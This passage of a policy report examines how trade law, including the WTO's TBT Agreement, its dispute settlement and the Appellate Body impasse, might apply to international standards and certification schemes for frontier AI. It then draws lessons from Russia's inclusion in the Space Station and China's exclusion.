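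The best-known of these is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets AI policies, makes named people responsible for them, assesses risks and reviews how well these measures work. Outside auditors can certify the organisation, but they don't check its models, so a company can be certified without safety-testing any of them. Other SC 42 documents define terms, give guidance on risk management and describe ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. None sets a threshold for dangerous abilities in frontier models.

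In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write European standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has endorsed these standards, a company that follows them can presume that its high-risk system meets the matching parts of the law. The work overran its original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The Europeans did not simply adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because it deals mostly with an organisation's own objectives and risks, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. If another WTO member objected, the EU could use the same reasoning to argue that the ISO standard is inappropriate for the Act's aim.

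Only European countries can belong to CEN and CENELEC, so their standards are not international in the WTO's sense. The EU notified its draft of the AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021, more than two years before adopting it, which gave other WTO members a chance to comment. Governments have also notified rules for products that contain AI, such as medical devices.

Government AI safety institutes have done the most work on testing frontier models. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and had run three joint exercises by July 2025, in which institutes from several countries gave the same models similar tasks and compared the results. The first used an openly available model from Meta, a later one tested several languages, and the third looked at AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive data or helped with fraud. Small differences in task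 setup could change the results, which is a good reason to want a common method. But these exercises are not standards, and the network chooses its own members.

### A test before release

Suppose a government bans the sale of any household robot run by an AI model until the model passes a test showing that it refuses dangerous instructions. A robot is a product, so the TBT Agreement applies to both the requirement and the test.

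If SC 42 had published a suitable test, the government would have to use it as a basis for its rule. If the rule followed the standard fully, the government would also gain the presumption, and manufacturers could probably test once for many markets. If the only shared test came from the safety institutes' network, the government could still adopt it, but it would have to notify the draft and, if challenged, defend the rule as no stricter than necessary without the presumption. A country outside the network would be free to write a different test, and manufacturers could then face two, much as they did with WAPI.

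The two disputes suggest that an international standard need not stop a government from being stricter. Each government chooses its own level of protection, and the complainant has to prove that the standard would achieve it. Mexico failed to prove this in the tuna case. A government that wanted its robots to refuse nearly every dangerous instruction could therefore reject an international test with a lower pass mark, though it would need evidence that the lower mark was not enough.

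Slow revision is a more serious problem. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, and a published test of an AI model can go out of date long before then. A government could argue that an outdated test has become ineffective, but that would give every government an excuse to use its own test instead. A standard could avoid this by fixing only the test format. The format would stay public, as the principle of transparency requires, while each government kept its own questions secret and changed them as often as it liked.

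### Who should write the standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI. The ratings below come from the paper, but the last column is based on the Appellate Body's reasoning in the tuna case.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits | Open to all WTO members? |
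|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: the US, the EU and nine allied or friendly states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and testing methods | No |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans | No |
| SC 42, with safety institutes advising their national bodies | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces | Yes |

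SC 42 rates low on expertise because its members, the national standards bodies, are generalists that rely on outside advice, often from industry. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that institutes could provide the missing expertise as advisers, and that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42. That would restore the standards' legal weight, but SC 42 members who had no part in the drafting might want to reopen it.

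The Seoul group is the furthest along. Its safety institutes formed the core of the network, which Kenya also joined. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had dropped the word that June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new instructions included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. Seeking dominance is hard to reconcile with the principle that standards should not favour any one country.

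The second group had not formed by the end of 2025. China presented a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but the network did not include it. That autumn, the American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without Chinese testers and published critical results. Even a modest joint standard on incident response would have required the two to work together.

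SC 42 has continued to publish standards, including one in 2025 for the auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO, IEC and ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul that December. Although the committee is still poorly suited to writing the first test for a new danger, it would be a good place to turn a test that several institutes had already tried into a standard that other governments have to take seriously.

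### Where the agreement stops

The TBT Agreement covers goods, but companies sell most access to frontier models as an online service. The agreement covers the robot in the example, but probably not the same model sold to office workers by subscription. Lawyers disagree about cases in between, such as downloadable software. The EU did not have to settle the question when it notified the AI Act, because the act covers AI inside products as well as AI on its own.

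Services come under another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, whose rules on standards are weaker and apply only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. In those sectors, any assessment of whether a country's technical requirements are acceptable must take account of the international standards it applies, but the country has no general duty to base its rules on international standards. A footnote contains the same condition of openness, so a closed group's standard would have no special standing there either. In December 2021 nearly 70 members agreed on further rules for services, but on technical standards they promised only to encourage their regulators to use ones that come from open and transparent processes.

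## How the WTO settles disputes and what happened when a large member stopped supporting it

Peru could make Europe change its sardine rule because any WTO member can bring a case against any other, and the loser cannot veto the ruling. For about 25 years this gave trade rules more force than most international law. But since December 2019, a losing government has been able to stop a ruling by appealing to a tribunal that cannot hear cases because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges.

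### A dispute from start to finish

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a treaty that binds every member, sets out the steps for settling a dispute. All the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, take the formal decisions. A dispute over Spanish olives went through every step except an appeal.

In 2018 the United States imposed extra duties on ripe olives from Spain, arguing that growers received subsidies and that exporters sold below fair value. Spain's sales of these olives to the US fell from $67 million in 2017 to $20 million in 2022, according to Agroportal. The EU, which conducts trade policy for its member states, requested consultations, which are confidential talks, on 29 January 2019. If consultations don't settle a dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel. Of the nearly 332 cases members had brought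 by July 2005, only about 130 had reached the full panel process, according to the WTO's introductory guide *A unique contribution*.

The accused government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs of up to 37.5 per cent. If Brazil repeats the request at the next meeting, on 17 December, the WTO will set up the panel automatically, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026).

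A panel normally has three people, who serve as independent judges. If the two sides can't agree on them within 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose. A panel aims to report within six months, but the olives panel took over two years, from October 2019 to November 2021, according to the dates in antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS577*. The panel found against the American duties, and the WTO's members adopted its report that December without an appeal.

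A losing government usually gets no more than 15 months to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, or ask permission to retaliate by raising its own tariffs. Retaliation may only match the harm, and arbitrators settle disputes about the amount. In February 2024 a second panel found that the United States had not brought its duties on Spanish olives into line with WTO rules, according to The Local's *US faulted at WTO for not fixing Spanish olive tariffs as ordered* (2024). The EU asked to retaliate by about $30 million a year, and the arbitrators allowed $13.64 million, Third World Network reported. WTO members authorised the retaliation in December 2025, nearly seven years after the EU's first request. Even then, the United States argued that the EU could apply it only to trade connected with Spain, according to EIN Presswire's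 *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

The remedy covers continuing harm but not the sales that Spanish growers had already lost, so a government that breaks a rule for several years and then stops faces no penalty. Retaliation also works poorly for small countries. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to withhold $21 million a year in trade benefits from the United States, which had banned Antiguan online gambling companies, mainly by suspending protection for American copyrights and patents. WTO members authorised this in 2013, but Antigua never used it.

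### Why automatic adoption mattered

Before 1995, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade could adopt a ruling only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, so members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This rule, which lawyers call negative consensus, also applies to setting up a panel and authorising retaliation.

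Few international courts have powers comparable to the WTO's. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. At the WTO, the largest economies regularly had to defend themselves. Kucik's *The Crisis in Geneva* counts 154 complaints against the United States over 25 years, more than against the EU and China combined.

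Large members sometimes gave way. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on steel. The EU was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods and had chosen products, such as Florida citrus, from politically important states. President Bush lifted the tariffs the next month. The ruling made retaliation lawful and the EU's market was large enough for the threat to matter, so WTO staff did not have to force him.

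### How one member stopped the appeals

The founders required ordinary rather than negative consensus to appoint appeal judges, and the treaty provides no vote if consensus fails. The Appellate Body should have seven judges, who serve four-year terms, and three hear each case. The treaty also forbids members to adopt a panel's report while an appeal is under way. A member that blocks appointments can therefore leave an appeal with no one to hear it and the panel's report without legal effect.

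The Appellate Body judges' terms ran out one by one from June 2017. Only one judge remained in December 2019 and none a year later, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a chronology from Japan's trade ministry, METI. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the start of a selection process for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). About 130 members sponsor the proposal to fill the vacancies. President Obama's officials had refused to reappoint one judge in 2016, before the Trump administration, and President Biden's officials kept up the block.

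The United States argues that the judges gave themselves powers governments had never agreed to. According to the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the judges missed the 90-day limit on appeals, went on hearing cases after their terms had ended, reviewed facts when they had authority only over law, and expected panels to treat their earlier rulings as binding precedent. The Trade Representative also objected to rulings that limited American duties on subsidised or underpriced imports, and to the legal weight the judges gave, in the tuna case, to a committee's principles for writing standards.

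Some of the United States' complaints are plainly right. Under the treaty, appeals may "in no case" exceed 90 days, and Kucik found that the judges relied heavily on precedent. Defenders point to vague treaty texts and a lack of resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. There is little sign of bias against the United States, which lost 89 per cent of the disputes against it, compared with an average of 92 per cent for all members. But equal treatment doesn't settle the complaint that judges were making law. The United States' remedy is harder to defend, because it disabled the tribunal for all 166 members when the quarrel was with how the judges worked.

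The founders could have avoided this with a fallback like the one for panels, where the Director-General appoints the panelists if the parties can't agree. They could also have let sitting judges serve until members chose successors. Either rule would have let other members keep getting rulings, though neither would have made the United States comply with them.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

Governments call an appeal made since the tribunal stopped an appeal "into the void". Jorge Castro, the WTO's director of legal affairs, said there had been 25 by September 2026, four of them in the previous year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). A WTO annual report had already counted 25 disputes with pending appeals at the end of 2022, probably because it included appeals from before the tribunal stopped.

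The clearest example is the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on most Chinese goods. A panel ruled in September 2020 that they broke WTO rules, the United States appealed the next month, and the tariffs stayed. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed again in February 2026, this time against a ruling for China on American clean energy tax credits. The EU, which wants the Appellate Body back, did the same in November 2025 after losing to Indonesia over duties on stainless steel, according to Third World Network. Once one large member could escape rulings, others had less reason to accept their own losses.

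In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer has members to hear cases. MPIA members promise one another not to block rulings by appealing to that body. Instead, arbitrators hear their appeals under a clause of the WTO treaty that allows voluntary arbitration, and both sides accept the award as final. The MPIA had 61 members in March 2026 and had decided two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In one of those appeals, in July 2025, arbitrators ruled against China over court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries. A large state can therefore still accept a binding ruling, but only if it has volunteered to. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement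 doesn't help members with complaints against it.

Members still use the rest of the system. They have brought 55 new cases since the tribunal stopped, according to The Jakarta Post (2026), and panels still rule on them. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight disputes themselves. But the other side can now escape an unfavourable ruling, which weakens a complainant's negotiating position even in cases that never reach a panel. Talks on reform continue slowly. In September 2026 members agreed that they first needed to relearn the system's history, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

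### The lapse of the ban on digital customs duties

The need for consensus has also ended a rule that most members kept for decades. In 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as software downloads, e-books and streamed films. The promise was temporary, so ministers renewed it at their conferences. Rich countries wanted to make it permanent, while some developing countries worried about losing revenue as trade moved online.

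When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, almost the only substantive decision before them was whether to renew the promise, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). They failed to agree, and the promise lapsed. Cameroon later complained that most ministers leave such conferences after about two days, before the real decisions begin.

The lapse shows a risk of sunset clauses, which some scholars recommend for AI rules because the technology changes so fast. Under consensus, one member can block the renewal of a temporary rule, whereas repealing a permanent one requires everyone's agreement. An AI treaty could avoid this risk by keeping each rule in force until members agree on a replacement, or by letting a large majority renew it.

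A group of members had meanwhile negotiated a plurilateral Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which permanently bans such duties among its participants. It had 60 of the WTO's 166 members in May 2026 and 67 by October. Objectors have used the consensus rule to keep it out of the WTO's rulebook. The participants asked the Director-General to act as its depositary, the official who keeps the signed documents. The United States argued in October that she had no authority to do so, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). The WTO's dispute procedure covers only agreements in its rulebook, so the participants need another way to enforce their promises unless the agreement is added.

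### The national security exception

Trade treaties also let a government break their rules for security reasons. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article covers action on nuclear materials, action on arms and other goods that supply a military, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

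The United States reads the words "it considers" to mean that each government judges for itself and that panels cannot review that judgment. No panel has accepted this. The first panel to rule, in 2019, held that a government may define its own security interests in good faith, but that panels decide whether one of the listed circumstances exists and whether the action is plausibly connected to it.

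| Dispute | What the government did | Panel's view of the security defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory | Accepted: relations since 2014 were an emergency | Members adopted the report |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Saudi Arabia hindered a Qatari broadcaster's legal action and did not prosecute a pirate channel | Accepted for the first measure; rejected for the second, which had no plausible link to security | Saudi Arabia appealed; Qatar later ended the case |
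| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | Rejected: excess steel capacity was not an emergency in international relations | The United States appealed |
| Hong Kong against the United States, 2022 | A requirement to label Hong Kong goods as made in China | Rejected: tensions were not grave enough | The United States appealed |

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. On 12 December, three days after the steel rulings came out, China requested consultations in case DS615. WTO rules generally forbid members to limit exports except through taxes, and require them to treat all other members alike. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement.

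The chip controls might fare better before a panel than the steel tariffs did. The United States argued that the chips help China modernise its military, and the clause on supplying a military doesn't require an emergency. China could answer that most buyers are commercial companies. No panel had considered these arguments by the end of 2024 because China had not requested one. It had little to gain, since the United States could have blocked an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. China had also begun to restrict its own exports of chipmaking metals, and it might one day have to defend those restrictions on the same grounds as the United States.

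Governments have since used the security exception more freely. The United States also called its 2025 tariffs on Brazil a national security matter, according to The Annapurna Express' *US accepts Brazil's WTO consultation request over tariffs*. Almost any rule about frontier AI could involve security, so a government that disliked a ruling on AI could invoke the exception as well as appeal to the empty tribunal.

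### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for enforcing AI rules through trade. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulators enforce them. The plan relies on members' own laws instead of judges or a central enforcer. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and ban exports to those states of inputs such as advanced chips. A state that didn't apply these bans could lose its own certificate.

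That last condition addresses a common weakness of treaties. A government that punishes an offender loses trade, so each would like others to do it. Under the plan, enforcement happens by default, and a government would have to organise the others to avoid it. Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and if the United States finds a state's oversight below the organisation's standards, it can bar that state's airlines from flying there. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement.

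In a hypothetical breach, a mid-sized member's one ambitious AI company trains a model above the size that requires a licence, and the national regulator ignores it. The organisation's auditors, who assess the regulator and not the company, discover the lapse. They would presumably give the government time to correct it, since the plan includes help for struggling regulators. If the government does nothing, the country loses its certificate. Other members' customs officers then turn away its cars and medical devices if their software includes AI from that country, and other members' chip suppliers stop deliveries to it. Manufacturers who had nothing to do with the model press the government to act. It fines the company, strengthens the regulator and applies for a new certificate.

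This could take months, whereas the EU needed almost seven years to win the right to retaliate over olives. The penalty could also far exceed the harm, because nothing limits it to an equivalent amount. The hardest step is at the border, because an inspector can't tell where a developer trained the AI inside a car. Trager and colleagues compare this with tracing certified timber through a supply chain, but concede that software is harder to control than physical products. Many companies also sell AI online, where it doesn't pass through customs.

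The country could also complain to the WTO that members were discriminating against its goods. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to be upheld, either as measures to protect life or under the security exception. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the restrictions contributed to it, how much they limited trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was available. Basing the restrictions on international standards would help to justify them under the TBT Agreement, provided that the organisation setting the standards was open to every WTO member.

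A close precedent partly supports the plan. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the scheme, partly because American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had expected them all to copy American methods. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised other methods if they worked about as well. An AI organisation would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it judged whether a state's oversight worked instead of requiring a particular law.

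### If the largest producer stays uncertified

If the United States, the largest producer, refused certification, other members would have to reject the products of most leading AI companies. Hospitals, software firms and armed forces in those countries would lose access to the best models. American companies would lose foreign sales but keep a large home market.

Members would still have some leverage. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making the most advanced chips, and a ban on exporting the machines and chips would hurt American AI far more than lost sales would. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would be unlikely to impose one over a missing certificate. They rely on the United States for their defence, and Washington could answer with tariffs, claim the security exception and block any ruling by appealing it to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

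Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's exit could lead others to drop their restrictions in turn. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would give the United States influence over the standards, but it had influence in the WTO too. It had brought more complaints than any other member, 124 by Castro's count, and still disabled the tribunal when it disliked the rulings. The nuclear comparison is also weakened by the fact that, as Trager and colleagues note, inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt the states whose companies build the most capable models.

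Aviation enforcement works partly because the United States is among the enforcers and few airlines can afford to lose its market. The certification plan could work the same way against a smaller producer if the United States, the EU and China all took part. Without the United States, the remaining members could hold one another to the rules, roughly as the MPIA's members did.

They could also test each AI product sold in their markets without requiring certification from the developer's home state. An American company could then comply even if its government refused to join. Trager and colleagues allow for direct monitoring of companies, though they warn that it might make a state's certificate less valuable. Product tests would also miss models that a company uses only internally, and the American government would have to agree before foreign inspectors could examine those.

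## What followed when Russia was admitted to the Space Station and China was not

In 1993 the Space Station partners invited Russia to join. China asked later, and the United States refused. China now runs its own station, but it had planned one well before the refusal. Exclusion, whether by law or by the existing members, had more influence on who joined China's programme than on whether China had one. Advocates of broad membership often cite the Space Station when they warn that a capable state left out of a joint venture will build a rival, but the dates don't support that simple version of the story.

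### Why the partners invited Russia

In June 1993 the US House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the American space station, which had cost billions and had no hardware in orbit. Russia had run the Mir station since 1986 and planned a successor, but had almost no money. In March 1993 the heads of its space agency and of Energia, its main spaceflight company, had written to NASA that a joint station could save "billions of dollars".

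*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) gives the political reasons for admitting Russia. American officials feared that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to governments such as Iran's. Station contracts would give the engineers civilian work and bring hard currency into Russia. They would also show support for President Yeltsin and let Russia keep its human spaceflight programme, one of the last emblems of its great-power status. Russia's role also helped the station in Congress. A year after surviving by one vote, the station passed the House by more than a hundred.

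The United States made Russia's admission conditional on its following missile export rules. In 1992 a Russian state company had agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn extremely cold fuel, along with the technology to make more, for about $350 million. Washington said the contract broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to restrict missile exports, and put sanctions on the Russian and Indian space organisations. In June 1993 it threatened more sanctions while offering Russia the prospect of "billions" if it gave way, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. In July Russia agreed to follow the regime's rules and to withhold the manufacturing technology, though it could still deliver finished engines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that critics in Moscow accused the government of trading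 away the country's interests for American political support.

Europe, Japan and Canada had less say. The United States worked out Russia's role in direct talks with Moscow before presenting it to them, and they joined in the formal invitation on 6 December. Some Europeans worried that the Americans and Russians would form a bloc and leave them in a secondary role, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s role raises hopes and fears*.

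### What Russia's membership cost and achieved

NASA agreed to pay Russia up to $400 million through 1997, mostly for joint work on Mir. It faced further costs when the Russian government failed to fund the Service Module, which was to provide the station's first living quarters and its propulsion. GAO's *Space Station* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, recorded NASA's estimate that protecting the project against Russian failures would cost about $1.2 billion. NASA took $110 million of that from the station's research budget. In 1998 it also paid Russia $60 million for 4,000 hours of crew time and some storage space. FlightGlobal reported that problems with the module's schedule contributed to a two-year delay of the whole programme. The module reached orbit in July 2000.

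In December 2000, with NASA's funding, Logsdon and Millar brought together specialists on Russia to assess what the United States had gained. Most of them thought that the Russian companies working on the station obeyed export rules better than those without Western contracts, and hardly any major station contractor had been publicly implicated in a serious violation. One participant doubted that this mattered much, since basic missile technology was fifty years old and easy to find. The benefits were smaller further from the space industry, and few participants saw much effect on relations between the two countries.

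Congress was not satisfied either, and in 2000 it barred most new NASA payments to Russia for the station unless the President could certify that Russia was working to stop weapons technology from reaching Iran. Five years later it relaxed the ban because NASA would soon need seats on Russian spacecraft. American money gave Washington some influence over Russia, but that influence became harder to use as the two halves of the station came to depend on each other.

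Joining the International Space Station kept Russia from operating a separate station. The core of the planned Mir successor became the Service Module, and Russia brought Mir down in March 2001. But the partners had absorbed a rival that was already failing, since Russia could hardly have afforded a new station alone.

### How China came to be outside

While NASA was paying to keep Russian engineers busy, Congress was growing more suspicious of China. American companies had been launching satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and after two crashes in the mid-1990s some of their engineers advised the Chinese on the causes. In 1998 the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. Its May 1999 report alleged that such advice could improve China's long-range missiles, and that China had stolen designs for American nuclear warheads. Hung (2022), in *Did Exclusion Ignite China’s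 Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, notes that a Stanford University assessment the same year called the report's language inflammatory and some of its allegations poorly supported. By then Congress had moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons, which soon ended Chinese launches of American satellites.

China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a vice minister of science, said that China hoped to become the station's seventeenth partner. The European Space Agency and South Korea were in favour, Fox News reported, but the United States opposed it. Nine months earlier, China had destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, which did not help its case.

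The refusal became law in April 2011 through a clause in a spending act, known as the Wolf Amendment after Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia. It forbids NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. Congress later added an exception for activities that NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, carry no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involve no officials with a direct part in human rights abuses. NASA must notify Congress 30 days in advance.

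The ban does not cover cooperation among several countries, and Hung points out that the station is such a project. This exception is of limited use, because each partner has its own memorandum with NASA, and a memorandum with China would be the kind of bilateral agreement the amendment forbids.

The law has also deterred contacts that it allows. In 2013 NASA turned away Ji Wang, a Chinese researcher at Yale, from a meeting on its Kepler telescope. Several scientists boycotted the conference, and Wolf himself wrote to NASA that his amendment did not apply to meetings involving many countries.

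Congress still repeats the ban in NASA's funding acts, as the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) explains, and most of the pressure is to tighten it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025), a bill from a Florida Republican, would make the ban a standalone law. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America’s Future in Space* (2026) identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications with Chinese co-authors that may have broken the ban. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend it to all federally funded science. As of August, the rule was due to take effect in December 2026 and had drawn nearly half a million comments, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese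 state newspaper's summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

### Two stations and two Moon programmes

China launched the first module of its permanent station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished the station in late 2022. Tiangong is about a fifth the size of the International Space Station and has a crew of three. The older station is still more international, but Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) notes that Tiangong could be the only station with a permanent crew if the older one retires before its private successors are ready.

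The split has spread to the Moon. In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, principles for exploration that accompany NASA's Artemis programme. Russia had dismissed the programme as too US-centred, and in March 2021 it agreed with China to build an International Lunar Research Station instead. China plans a basic version by 2035 and a larger one by 2045. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reported in August that both countries meant to send robots to the Moon's south pole by the end of the year, because scientists expect to find ice there.

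In 2023 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counted 29 signatories of the Accords and a handful of partners for the Chinese lunar project. By early 2025 the Accords had more than 50 signatories. China now claims 17 countries and international organisations as partners, according to Wu, a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The groups overlap. South Africa works with both NASA and the Chinese project, and France and Brazil have signed the Accords while continuing to work with China. Italy, one of the first signatories, has supplied an instrument for a Chinese lunar mission.

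### What exclusion changed

According to an analysis published by the LSE in 2021, Chinese officials have said more than once that they would not have needed their own station if the partners had let them join the International Space Station. Wu also describes China's independent programme as a response to exclusion. The officials' statements deserve some weight, but it is convenient for them to blame the United States for the rivalry.

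China planned its own space station before it was refused a place on the International Space Station. On 21 September 1992 its top leaders approved a three-step programme, under which China would first send people into orbit and bring them back, then learn to dock spacecraft and run small laboratories, and finally operate a permanent station. The programme built on a crewed spaceflight project that had started under a 1986 research plan. Exclusion did not cause the programme, because the partners had not yet invited Russia and China would not ask to join for another fifteen years. But exclusion may have removed a reason to cut the programme back, since no partner in the International Space Station has built a second station while remaining a member. If the partners had admitted China in 2007, it might have settled for a module on the shared station.

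The evidence that exclusion sped up China's space program is weak as well. The Chinese government approved the construction plan for the permanent station in September 2010, seven months before the Wolf Amendment. It aimed to finish around 2020 and finished about two years late. China's first small laboratory reached orbit in September 2011, five months after the amendment, so its engineers must have done most of the work beforehand. Hung concludes that the amendment was at most a minor stimulus. *Tame the wolf, release the panda*, a February 2026 article in The Space Review that calls for repeal, claims that the restrictions accelerated China's independent development. It relies on a 2019 commentary for this claim and doesn't compare the dates.

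China also had help from Russia. One of the specialists Logsdon and Millar consulted said that Shenzhou, China's crewed spacecraft, was clearly an upgrade of Russia's Soyuz. The United States had brought Russia into the station partly to stop rocket technology from spreading, but Russian expertise reached China anyway. An American ban on cooperation cannot isolate a country that can buy what it needs from one of the station's members.

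Hung's best example of exclusion speeding China up is the much older case of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950 because American officials suspected him of communism. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. The United States had sent an expert to a country that had few, whereas the Wolf Amendment withheld cooperation from a programme that already had trained engineers and a budget.

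The record best supports the claim that exclusion helped make Tiangong a rival station open to other partners. Since 2014 China has offered other countries experiments, flights and even docking ports for their own modules. It worked with the UN to choose a first group of projects, which involved 17 countries, including Germany, Italy and Switzerland. By April 2026 it was preparing to receive a Pakistani astronaut. China could have offered other governments little of this as a junior partner in the International Space Station. Because it owns a separate station, it decides who comes and can contrast its invitations with the American refusal. China might have sought foreign partners for prestige anyway, but exclusion gave it a reason to found a rival institution, one that serves the same purpose and competes for the same members.

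Russia was a full partner in the International Space Station for more than two decades, but it chose China's lunar project over NASA's. According to the LSE analysis, Russia could not accept a programme that NASA had conceived, planned and directed. Its partnership in the station did not commit it to NASA's lunar project, where it would have had less influence.

### The case for keeping China out

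The amendment's defenders argue that China's civilian space programme can't be separated from its armed forces. Bill Nelson, who led NASA under President Biden, said it "is, in reality, their military space program". China's military runs the country's astronaut programme, and much of the technology for docking with a satellite would also be useful for attacking one. Defenders also cite espionage, because cooperation would give Chinese engineers regular contact with American colleagues and facilities. The certification rule requires NASA to look for risks before that contact begins.

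Opponents of the Wolf Amendment reply that ordinary export controls already cover nearly all space technology. The Space Review quotes a former astronaut, Leroy Chiao, who told the Senate in 2014 that fears of espionage were exaggerated. The amendment has had no visible effect on China's treatment of its citizens, one of Wolf's main concerns. Opponents' frequent claim that Tiangong proves the policy failed is weaker, because a law can protect American technology without stopping China from developing its own. Neither side has published good evidence on how much theft the ban has prevented.

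The United States treated Russia and China differently because of what each could offer and what Washington feared from each. Military links don't explain the difference, since Energia and Khrunichev, the Russian companies with the biggest stake in the joint station, also made military spacecraft and missile parts. Russia had long experience with space stations, needed American money, and worried officials mainly because it was weak. In 2007, China had flown only three astronauts, could pay its own way, and worried Washington because it was getting stronger. The United States therefore had less to gain from China than from Russia, and less influence over it.

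John Logsdon, who had edited the assessment of Russia's membership, took a calmer view of the split in Scientific American's 2021 article *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate in Space?* He expected both cooperation and competition between two blocs, one led by each country, and thought this was "not necessarily a bad thing", since competition with the Soviet Union had taken Americans to the Moon. He denied that the two countries were in a race. He still wanted Congress to debate the amendment properly instead of renewing it every year.

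Logsdon's point is fair for exploration, where a second programme can produce science that the first would not have. China, for example, brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. But he did not mention two fatal accidents during the race he praised, which historians attribute partly to haste. In 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, and a Soviet cosmonaut died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

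### Galileo, the British bomb and states that built no rival

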